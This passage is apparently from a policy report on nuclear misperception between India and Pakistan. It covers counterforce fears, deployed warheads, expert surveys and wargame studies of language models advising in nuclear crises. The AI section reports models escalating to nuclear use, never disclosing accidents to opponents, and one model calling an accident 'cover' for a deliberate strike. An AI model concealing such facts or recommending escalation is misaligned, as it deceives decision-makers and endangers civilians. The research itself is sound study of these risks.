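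Pakistan can also make its mobile missiles harder to find by using decoys, which are fairly cheap because a launcher is a large truck with some special equipment. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and believed that they had destroyed about 80 launchers. Clary and Narang report that the aircrews had mostly hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel tankers, and probably destroyed no launchers. India has better drones than the Americans had then and has studied Pakistan for decades, but a confident report that it has found the launchers could still be wrong.

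Pakistan has built underground sites that may hold dozens of launchers or none, so India might have to use a warhead on each entrance to be safe. Aircraft would add more targets. Pakistan can disperse its fighters to about 35 long runways, and some types could use another 43 shorter ones. Clary and Narang estimate that India might need nearly 100 warheads for the airfields alone.

### Is India tempted?

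Clary and Narang nevertheless argue that India has been building the means for such a strike. They start from a difficulty in India's policy of massive retaliation. If Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil, the policy would commit India to killing millions of civilians, which many people doubt it would do. If India replied with a small nuclear strike instead, Pakistan could still destroy Indian cities. Destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons would seem to avoid both problems, but India would probably have to do so before Pakistan fired them.

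They support this with statements by former officials. The clearest comes from B. S. Nagal, a retired general who once headed India's Strategic Forces Command. In 2019 he wrote that a policy of first use could suit an "unstable and unpredictable adversary", provided India could find and track the adversary's nuclear weapons in all weathers. They also point to what India has bought and built: accurate missiles, better satellites, missile defences, and work on missiles with several warheads. They think a force meant only to retaliate against cities would not need so much accuracy.

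The Indian scholar Rajagopalan (2020) replies in detail in *India and Counterforce*. He argues that retired officers' calls for a new policy show, if anything, that the old one is still in force. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser whom Clary and Narang quote as hinting at flexibility, has repeatedly defended the promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Rajagopalan also explains the technology differently, saying that India's long-range missiles are meant for China and its missile defences protect the leaders in Delhi who would have to order retaliation. Its spy satellites, in his account, look for militants, and India brought forward the launch of one after the 2008 attack on Mumbai. He thinks India's defence scientists pursue accuracy largely for prestige, an explanation Narang himself once offered.

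Rajagopalan's strongest argument is that India had too few missiles for a disarming strike. He calculated that it would need between 110 and 251 longer-range missiles, assuming it used two or three against each Pakistani missile and kept 20 back for China. It had at most 60 nuclear missiles of all ranges. He also noted that India's arsenal was smaller than Pakistan's. That is no longer true, but India would still be far short of his estimate.

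His calculation is less reassuring about the first hours of a crisis, because it treats each Pakistani missile as a separate target. Before the missiles disperse, many of them may be in the same few garrisons, where one warhead could destroy several. A disarming strike would therefore be most feasible before Pakistan had moved anything. Pakistani commanders presumably know this, which gives them a reason to move the missiles early even if they think India probably has no plan for such a strike.

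Clary and Narang do not recommend a disarming strike. They doubt that it would work, now or later, and warn that even talking about it could lead both sides to use nuclear weapons early. War on the Rocks noted that some critics also questioned this warning and doubted that a shift in Indian strategy would be destabilising.

Rajagopalan is more convincing about India's plans, while Clary and Narang are more convincing about Pakistan's likely reaction. Pakistan has to judge satellites and missiles by what they can do, and a satellite India bought to watch militants can also photograph a missile garrison. Rajagopalan adds that an Indian government could drop the no-first-use promise to look tough, without building the forces for a first strike. Doing so would frighten Pakistan and gain India very little.

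### How new weapons affect readiness and warning

Several newer weapons make the fear worse, each in a different way.

A canister is a sealed tube that stores, carries and launches a missile. It protects the fuel and lets a crew fire quickly, often with the warhead already fitted. When India stored its warheads separately from its missiles, it had to move and assemble components to prepare for war, which Pakistan might have detected. With canisters, there may be nothing to detect, so Pakistan could no longer be reassured by seeing no preparations and might become suspicious of any missile on the move. India would also lose the safety of storing warheads separately, and would rely more on codes and on rules requiring two people to agree.

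A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads can strike several places at once. India tested its Agni-V with this technology in March 2024. Pakistan is developing the Ababeel to carry multiple warheads too, but Kristensen and Korda count only a few successful tests, more than six years apart, and think it unlikely that Pakistan had deployed it by January 2026. Such missiles also put more of a country's warheads in one place. If an enemy could destroy three warheads by hitting one launcher, it would have more reason to strike first, and the launcher's owner would have more reason to fire before losing it.

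Pakistan says it is building the Ababeel to get past India's missile defences. To be useful in a disarming strike, those defences would have to stop only the few missiles that survived it, rather than a full attack. Indian scientists once claimed a success rate of 99.8 per cent, which Clary and Narang find hard to believe. If the real figure were 80 per cent and five missiles survived, the chance of stopping all five would be about one in three (0.8⁵). Pakistan could also aim at undefended cities. India has more than 60 cities with over a million people, and Rajagopalan expects the system to cover Delhi and one or two others at most.

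Still, Pakistan has seen some reasons for concern. The Belfer Center notes that India used a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy one of its own satellites in a 2019 test. In May 2025 India may have intercepted most of the ballistic missiles that Pakistan fired. These were short-range conventional missiles, so the result is weak evidence of how India's defences would perform against a nuclear attack with faster missiles and decoys, but that difference might not reassure Pakistani military planners.

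Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound, as ordinary ballistic missiles can, but they fly lower and can turn. One averaging 2 kilometres a second would cover 600 kilometres in five minutes, hardly faster than the ballistic missile on a flattened path that Mian and colleagues simulated in 2003. At these distances, their ability to turn matters more than their speed, because radar operators cannot project the missile's path to tell whether it is heading for an airbase or for the nuclear headquarters a mile away. An Indian defence scientist said in 2011 that the Shourya, a hypersonic missile with a range of 750 kilometres, would "surprise our adversaries".

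A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack might decide to launch them as soon as its sensors reported one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push countries towards this policy, and Hussain and Khan fear that India will adopt it. Pakistan could not launch that quickly while it stores its warheads separately from its missiles. It would more likely start by fitting some warheads to missiles in peacetime or letting crews disperse with them sooner, which would increase the risk of accident or theft in a country with many armed militants.

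### Twelve warheads at sea

India may have started mounting warheads on missiles in peacetime. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook lists 12 of India's warheads as deployed, meaning mounted on missiles or kept with operational forces. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, published in India's World, reports that every earlier edition listed all of India's warheads as stored.

The estimate of India's deployed warheads is less certain than it looks. Kristensen and Korda write only that India "may have started" to put a few warheads on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. SIPRI likewise says, in a press release quoted by The Wire, that India "may now occasionally deploy" a small number. Kristensen and Korda infer this from India's use of canisters and its submarine patrols. For China, which they estimate has up to 34 deployed warheads, they could also draw on published American assessments and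 private remarks by American officials. They cite nothing comparable for India, and India's defence ministry has not confirmed the estimate.

The inference is still reasonable, because a submarine that had to return to port for its warheads during a crisis would be of little use for retaliation, and an enemy might attack it there. An unnamed former admiral told The Wire that India's first missile submarine, the Arihant, carried nuclear-armed missiles on the patrol that Modi announced in 2018. Clary and Narang's interviews suggest that SIPRI may even be undercounting India's deployed warheads. Former officers told them that India kept some land-based missiles at very high readiness in peacetime, but SIPRI's estimate includes no warheads for those missiles.

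In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, the former Pakistani ambassador Akram (2026) says that the deployment is obviously aimed at Pakistan. He argues that India is too weak to risk a confrontation with China, and links the warheads to a possible disarming strike. He says the warheads may be on all three of India's missile submarines, whereas SIPRI estimates that they are on one. He also says that Narang has advocated an Indian first strike, but Narang warns against one in his article with Clary.

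Akram's argument about range is stronger. The Arihant's K-15 missile flies about 700 kilometres, so from Indian waters it can reach Pakistan but no large Chinese city. The K-4 can fly about 3,500 kilometres but still needed more testing after a launch in December 2025. Rajagopalan answers that India designed the submarine for longer-range missiles and has been slow to finish them. India's weakness compared with China is also a reason to want a hidden force. A dozen warheads on one submarine could not disarm Pakistan and are much better suited to retaliation.

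A country whose force can survive an attack should be calmer, because it need not fire quickly. But a submerged submarine is hard to contact, so India might be slow to send new orders or recall the boat in a crisis. Akram also recalls the BrahMos accident of March 2022 and warns that a similar launch could now be catastrophic. The comparison is loose, because the warheads that SIPRI counts are on a submarine, under different controls from the air force's conventional BrahMos missiles. Still, a similar error would be far more dangerous with a nuclear-armed missile.

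Pakistan also plans to put nuclear missiles on submarines. It has tested the Babur-3, a cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres, and is buying eight submarines from China that may carry it. These submarines would also fight conventional battles. Clary and Narang point out that India would therefore have ordinary military reasons to attack them in port at the start of a war, before they could hide. If submarines with nuclear missiles had been in Karachi's harbour in May 2025, when Pakistan reportedly feared an attack there, Pakistan would have had to decide whether to send them to sea, and India would have had to judge the reason for any departure.

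## AI advice to commanders, as tested in simulated nuclear crises

A commander who has found an enemy launcher still doesn't know what the enemy means to do with it, and could ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Lieutenant General Sahni said that the Indian Army would soon have a language model, but he was describing tools for conventional fighting, not nuclear command. His remarks and what is known of Pakistan's military AI centres don't show whether a commander in either country has asked a language model for advice in a crisis.

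Both governments have said that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons. An AI model could still affect the decision if officers used it to summarise reports or draw up options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out more creative solutions.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test in which language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Later tests have looked more closely at nuclear choices.

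### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

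On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose an announcement and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to destroying the enemy's capital, and each had a score hidden from the models. Limited air strikes scored 60, all-out conventional war 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450 and general nuclear war 1,000.

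| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Nuclear use, by Payne's count (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| General nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side took an action scoring 450 or more. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, but the count includes threats to destroy cities, which score 850 or 950. Payne notes that such a threat came three times without any earlier nuclear strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower. General nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action that a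 random accident built into the game turned into general war.

The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but a player who made a concession would usually have lost territory, and territory decided the game. The results are better evidence of how the models tried to win than of what they would advise a government that wanted to avoid a war.

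The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a rule in the prompt and did not reduce the model's processing time. An officer who told a model that this was the last chance to act might therefore get different advice because of the wording. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

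### Predicting the other side's next move

The predictions are the part of the study that bears most directly on misperception. Payne calculated two figures for each model:

average error = mean of |actual − predicted|

bias = mean of (actual − predicted)

A positive bias means that opponents did more, on average, than the model predicted. The last column gives the share of the total error that came from underestimating the opponent, calculated as (average error + bias) / (2 × average error).

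| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more | Error due to underestimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 46% |
| Gemini | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression. Claude made a fair number of errors in both directions, but they nearly cancelled out, so its bias was close to zero.

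Either bias could be dangerous in South Asia. If Indian leaders had consulted a model with GPT-5.2's bias before 7 May 2025, it might have wrongly predicted that Pakistan would not retaliate. A model with Gemini's bias, used by Pakistani officers on 10 May, might have misidentified the strikes on their air bases as the start of a disarming attack.

The scores are too coarse to show how well a model would have done in the May 2025 crisis. Border incursions score 50 and strikes deep inside the opponent's territory score 90, so almost all the fighting would fall within a 40-point range. If a model had predicted a border skirmish on the night India struck Nur Khan, its prediction would have counted as within 50 points of the actual event.

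Predictions were worst when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, so its opponents began to discount its threats. In one game, Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a limited nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident turned it into general war.

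### Accidents that no model admitted

Payne built accidents into the game to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. At the nuclear levels, an action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being one to three steps more severe than the one the model chose. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

The prompts included a suggestion to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none of the models ever did. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

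The models had some reason to suspect that escalation was deliberate. Claude went beyond its announced action in at least 60 per cent of its moves scoring above 200, so its unannounced escalations were often intentional. In March 2022, Pakistani officers had better grounds for suspecting a mistake. The models' silence is harder to excuse. After the BrahMos launch, India needed to make one short phone call, and an adviser that saw an advantage in ambiguity might have recommended against it.

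### The same questions asked for India and Pakistan

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios involving real countries, written by specialists in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order.

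The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The last two show how consistent each model was across all the escalation questions.

| Model | Advising India | Advising Pakistan | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 16% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 25% | 25% | 42% |
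| ERNIE 4.5 | 6% | 9% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 17% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 22% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 14% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14% | 22% | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 11% | 20% | 43% | 24% |

Every model recommended nuclear options more often to Pakistan than to India. Nearly all of these were threats, as each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. The difference may be reasonable, given the two countries' positions on first use. Jensen and colleagues found that models often reasoned from a country's stated policies, and they do not call the difference a bias. But if an Indian officer asked such a model what Pakistan was likely to do, the answer might draw on the same association between Pakistan and nuclear options. The benchmark does not test this, because its questions cover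 only what the advised country should do.

A more basic problem is that the models gave inconsistent advice. On about a quarter of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different answer.

The scenarios omit the details of particular historical cases, so none reproduces a South Asian crisis. One scenario, in which an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, comes close to Pakistan's fears. In the published example, Gemini advises the United States to answer China with a nuclear threat. The question presents the loss as a fact, whereas on 10 May 2025 Pakistani officers would first have had to work out whether India was aiming at their nuclear weapons at all.

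An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024), used a border dispute in which France and Pakistan faced India as one of its crises. In its tests, rewording a question, or just asking it again, could change a model's decision.

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the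 language. Touchent did not test Hindi or Urdu, so the study does not show whether an Indian or Pakistani officer would get different advice in those languages.

### Would a human adviser do better?

The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show that a model would advise a leader worse than a general would. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the same US–China wargame, which had no nuclear options, to language models and national-security experts. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive.

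Comparing the models with real leaders isn't fair either. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but those leaders risked losing real cities, which a model in a simulation does not. People also make serious mistakes without AI, as the officers at Srinagar did in 2019.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. The finding that advice changes with the model, the wording or the country is more likely to last, because researchers found it using several study designs. It is much less clear how a model would handle a false signal. In Payne's game, each side always learned what the other had done, though not whether the action was intentional. The game included no false radar reports of missiles and no forged confessions from generals.

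### When a model questioned the warning

One of Payne's scenarios tested how models react to alarming intelligence by giving both players a report that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose general nuclear war on the fourth turn.

Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that another part of its briefing described the intelligence as only moderately reliable, with "significant gaps". It wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and it began by offering to return to the pre-crisis positions. Later in the game, which it eventually won, it suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack.

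This is the best evidence in these studies that a model could help. An adviser that pointed out the weakest part of a warning would help an officer who was frightened or had not slept. It could also remind a leader how the same troop movement might look to the other side. The evidence is thin because it comes from one game, in which the text contained the contradiction and Claude later escalated. Models may be more useful between crises. Payne suggests running thousands of simulated crises to find dangerous situations in advance, if researchers first check where the models reason differently from people.

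*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that automation bias will decline as people learn how AI systems behave, so experience might also make officers better at judging when to trust a model. The paper argues that countries are less likely to use AI dangerously if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Pakistan fears a disarming strike, so by this argument it has more reason than India to take risks with AI.

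### Threats that a machine would carry out

Some governments might want a machine to do more than advise. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation could make the threat more believable, since a leader who has handed the decision to a machine cannot easily back down.

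Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat if Russia had automated it. Members of parliament were 9 points more likely to favour backing down if the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have been less sure what a machine would do.

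The effects are modest, and British opinion about Russia is a weak guide to how Indian or Pakistani leaders would react. But Schwartz and Horowitz think automation will especially tempt governments that fear an enemy could kill their leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Dead Hand, for that reason. If it lost contact with the leadership after signs of a nuclear attack, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer.

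A false warning would be far more dangerous with such a system. In the earlier made-up example, about 99 per cent of a single radar's alarms were false in normal conditions, and about half were false in a crisis. A machine that launched on that alarm alone would start a nuclear war by mistake each time the alarm was false. False reports of troop movements could also trigger a launch. If Pakistan automated a threat to respond to the loss of territory, the system would need reports of where Indian troops were, and in May 2025 Indian television channels falsely reported that Indian troops had taken Islamabad.

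To build such a system, Pakistan would first have to stop storing its warheads separately from its missiles. It could also bluff, because India could not reliably check whether the system existed. If India believed the bluff, its commanders would have to worry that a stray missile like the one in 2022 could set off a nuclear launch before they could explain the accident. If a human could stop the machine, an explanation might prevent the launch, but the threat would be less believable.

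## How Indian and Pakistani specialists see the same technologies and the same crisis

Officers' existing beliefs about a country partly determine whether they see a stray missile from it as an accident or an attack. The most direct evidence of such beliefs comes from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, which surveyed specialists in 2024 and brought Indians and Pakistanis together for private talks. One of its researchers, McClafferty, later interviewed 30 people about the fighting of May 2025. Most participants were researchers or former officials, so their views are a better guide to opinion around the two governments than to what a commander would think during an attack.

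### Eleven technologies, three groups of experts

In July and August 2024, BASIC invited 109 specialists to fill in an online questionnaire, and 44 did: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from other countries. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) reported the results in April 2025, so the answers show what specialists thought before the fighting that May.

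The respondents rated 11 technologies from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), both for preventing crises and for managing them. Among other things, BASIC asked whether each technology would provoke or deter an attack, make the two sides misread each other, or leave leaders less time to decide. These are some of the average scores for preventing crises.

| Technology | Indian | Pakistani | Other |
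|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Weapons that destroy satellites | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| AI for command and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Quantum technology for command and surveillance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Most scores are below 4, the neutral point. The Pakistanis were gloomier than the Indians, mainly about four technologies in which India is clearly ahead: hypersonic missiles, missile defence and two kinds of anti-satellite weapon. Across all 11 technologies, the Pakistani scores add up to 5 points less than the Indian ones, and these four account for 4 of those points. On the other seven, the two groups differ by only about 0.1 on average.

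Repussard and colleagues suggest that experts judge a technology more favourably when their own country has it. But the outsiders in the third group gave almost the same scores as the Indians on hypersonic missiles and both kinds of anti-satellite weapon, and were closer to the Indians than to the Pakistanis on missile defence. So the Indians do not seem to have been unusually generous to their own side's weapons. The Pakistanis may have exaggerated the danger, or may have thought harder about it because the weapons could be aimed at them.

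The smaller differences mean very little. With 13 Indians, one person changing an answer by 3 points would move the average by 0.23, which is more than the whole gap between Indians and Pakistanis on AI for information warfare. BASIC did not publish how widely the answers varied, but a rough calculation shows how large a gap has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

margin ≈ 2s√(1/13 + 1/20) ≈ 0.7s

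Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers differ within a group. If s was 1.5, the margin is about 1.1 points, and only the gap on hypersonic missiles exceeds it. If s was 1, all four big gaps exceed the margin. The true margins are probably wider, because respondents could skip questions about technologies they did not know well.

The formula also assumes a random sample, which this was not. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the people it invited, and people who answer a questionnaire from a group that promotes dialogue may be keener on dialogue than their colleagues. (BASIC says that the Pakistani response rate was double the others. In fact 20 replies is about half as many again as 13.)

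BASIC also asked how advanced each technology was in the two countries. Respondents generally put India ahead, though this may be partly because Pakistan publishes less. The exception was AI for information warfare, where each country's respondents thought the other country was ahead. Repussard and colleagues point out that governments show off their missiles but not their propaganda. Each group has presumably also seen far more of the propaganda aimed at its own country.

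This belief could do harm even if neither country is very good at such deception. An officer who thinks the enemy leads in AI fakery has reason to doubt its genuine messages, such as an admission that a missile went astray.

All three groups were most hopeful about quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to build better sensors and communications that are harder to intercept. Neither country's armed forces are close to using it widely. The experts generally judged a technology more harmful the more developed they thought it was. Repussard and colleagues expect quantum technology to lose its good reputation as soon as one country gains a lead. When BASIC raised the subject in person a few months later, some people were already more suspicious of it.

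### Why people think their own weapons are harmless

That meeting took place in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024. One participant said their country was developing quantum computing to protect itself from cyberattacks, so it threatened nobody. A participant from the other country replied that the same technology would make its owner much better at launching them. BASIC does not say which participant was Indian.

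Repussard and colleagues see two problems in this exchange. The first is what scholars call a defensive self-image. People who know they have no plan to attack tend to assume their opponent knows it too. If the opponent then says it is frightened, they think it is pretending, and if it buys weapons in response, they think it must be planning something. The American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger reasoned this way in 1983, when the Soviet Union objected to a planned American missile shield. He said the Soviets need not worry because "they know perfectly well that we will never launch a first strike".

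The second problem remains even if nobody makes that mistake, because many weapons, including India's missile interceptors, are useful for both attack and defence. Pakistani officials could fully believe that India's present government plans no disarming strike and still worry about a later one that would inherit the same interceptors.

India usually answers that it is arming against China. At a second meeting, in Istanbul in February 2025, participants discussed why this does not reassure Pakistan. Weapons built for use against China can also reach Pakistan, but giving them up would leave India weaker against China. One participant talked of Indians seeing the situation as Pakistanis do, however uncomfortable that is, but an Indian leader who did so would still have to choose between reassuring Pakistan and keeping those weapons.

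Pakistanis also worry about the technology the United States might give India, and Indians worry about what China might give Pakistan. Some participants in Istanbul thought Pakistan's access to Chinese technology was more limited than most people assume. Three months later, Indian pilots faced a Chinese-made missile that flew farther than they had reportedly expected, which is unlikely to have eased Indian fears.

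### When the crisis began and who escalated it

McClafferty found that Indians date the start of the May 2025 crisis to the Pahalgam killings on 22 April, which they regard as an attack sponsored by the Pakistani state, while Pakistanis date it to 7 May, when India struck across the border.

The date chosen as the start of the crisis determines who was responding to whom. Indians who start on 22 April can think that the strikes of 7 May made the two sides even, which is why India's offer to stop there seemed reasonable in New Delhi. They would then count any Pakistani retaliation as a new escalation. Pakistanis who start on 7 May see an attack that Pakistan had not yet answered.

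They also disagree about what happened between those dates. Pakistan offered to take part in a joint investigation of the killings, which it presented as openness. Some former Indian officials told McClafferty that they distrusted the offer because India had given Pakistan evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attack and, in their view, Pakistan did nothing useful with it. Many Indians therefore saw the offer as a ploy, and Pakistanis took India's refusal as a sign that India had no evidence it was willing to let others check.

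McClafferty counts India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty, a day after the killings, as deliberate escalation, even though it involved no weapons. Several interviewees called it a sharp break with the past because the treaty had survived every earlier crisis.

Each side credits itself with keeping the fighting under control. In *One Year After Pahalgam*, an article for South Asian Voices, Pervaiz (2026) compares claims in books and essays from the two countries. Indian writers mention that India waited 15 days before striking and fired from its own airspace. The Pakistani politician Bilawal Bhutto Zardari said that Pakistan's air force had locked on to 20 Indian jets and chosen to shoot down only six. Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, said that Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missile, which might have sent a more alarming signal, and used more plainly conventional weapons.

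Pervaiz argues that if both sides had been as careful as they say, the crisis would not have grown so quickly. She quotes the Pakistani analyst Naeem Salik, who compares the escalation to an elevator rather than a ladder because the fighting skipped so many steps. This is a fair objection to the claims of control, but it does not show that either side is lying about restraint. A government can hold back a great deal and still do far more than its opponent expected. Neither side saw the options that the other left unused, India on 7 May and Pakistan on 10 May.

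The interviews are better evidence of how specialists explain the crisis now than of what leaders believed at the time. McClafferty conducted them after both governments had publicly settled on their versions of events, and she combines them with official statements and published essays. She identifies interviewees only by number and does not say how many came from each country. Former officers may also have felt bound to defend their old service. Still, if people who can speak anonymously and no longer hold office mostly repeat their own country's version, that version has probably spread well beyond official statements.

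### Two lessons of success

Most specialists on each side took May 2025 as proof of what they already believed. The Indians concluded that there is room for limited war, and the Pakistanis that deterrence held. Pervaiz reports an argument by Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the SPD, that India would not have ordered its forces to avoid Pakistani military targets on 7 May if it had not been deterred. An Indian officer would describe the same order as a free choice by a confident government. Both the order and the ceasefire are consistent with either explanation, so neither side has had to change its mind.

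In Pakistan Politico's *Two Rivals. One Crisis. A War Of Narratives*, Rabia Akhtar calls this difference more dangerous than the crisis. She expects India to push harder next time and Pakistan to push back sooner. One of McClafferty's interviewees similarly called the mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis.

These warnings come from a small, connected group. Akhtar is a fellow of BASIC and helped to write its survey report. Her comparison rests on two essays that BASIC published, and McClafferty cites her. But others have noticed the rival claims of victory. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reported them four months after the fighting, and AsiaNews' *Delhi and Islamabad one year on from the war* (2026) found both countries still celebrating the following May. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) concluded from several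 think tanks' assessments that the fighting may have lowered the threshold for another conflict.

If gunmen carried out another attack like Pahalgam, Indian planners who believe that Pakistan will accept a limited strike, and who remember losing aircraft on 7 May, might begin by destroying air defences. Pakistani planners who believe that retaliation ended the last crisis might fire ballistic missiles on the first night instead of waiting until the fourth. Each side would then see the other do something that its own understanding of 2025 had led it to think the other would not dare to do. Without the two days in which drones mostly took the place of missiles, both sides would have much less time to find out that a radar track was false or that a missile had hit the wrong place.

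A former official or expert whom McClafferty interviewed expects that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but at the level where this one stopped. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack with force and would not distinguish between the attackers and a government that sponsored them. A leader who has said this publicly, and has told voters that force worked last time, will find it hard to do less after another attack.

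According to another South Asian Voices article, the claims of victory also helped both governments end the fighting through negotiation. McClafferty agrees that the claims let leaders stop without seeming to back down, though she finds no evidence that they were decisive.

### Misunderstanding or real conflict?

BASIC's work leans towards the idea that India and Pakistan are in a security dilemma, in which each arms out of fear and so frightens the other. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly rejects this in his book *Deadly Impasse*. According to a review from the scholarly network H-Net, carried by the American think tank FPRI (2017), he calls Pakistan a "greedy state", a technical term for one that wants territory, wealth or prestige for reasons other than safety. He points out that India has repeatedly said it does not want Pakistani territory, and that Pakistan has kept provoking it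 anyway, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2016).

Many Pakistanis would agree that greed is the problem, but they would attribute it to India. Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India in May 2025 of wanting to dominate the region, and Pakistani writers describe India as the country trying to overturn the existing order. Participants in BASIC's meetings disagreed about whether misperception or a real clash of interests drives the rivalry.

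Ganguly's view has a good deal in its favour, because both countries want Kashmir and accurate information about missiles will not settle who should have it. The survey does not refute him either, since the two groups could give different scores without either having misunderstood anything. An Indian hypersonic missile is more dangerous to Pakistan than to India, so they may both have judged it correctly. BASIC could have tested for a defensive self-image by asking each group to predict the other's scores, but none of its questions did this.

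People who believe the conflict is real also tend to think that distrust is sensible and that secrecy and ambiguity help deter the enemy. If they are right, some of the misperception in South Asia is intended by a government. Pakistan keeps its nuclear thresholds vague on purpose, and it had no reason to tell Indian pilots its new missile's range.

But even governments with opposed aims can share an interest in correcting a particular mistake. In March 2022 India had not meant to fire at Pakistan, and Pakistan gained nothing from wondering whether the launch was deliberate. A quick, believable explanation would have served both, whoever is to blame for the larger conflict.

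## Agreements and proposals for preventing or correcting false signals

India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their armies and five written agreements that could keep a mistake from looking like an attack. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. Negotiators wrote the agreements between 1988 and 2007, when they worried mostly about raids on nuclear plants, military exercises that might hide an invasion and tests of ballistic missiles. None of the agreements mentions drones, cyberattacks or fabricated video.

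| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
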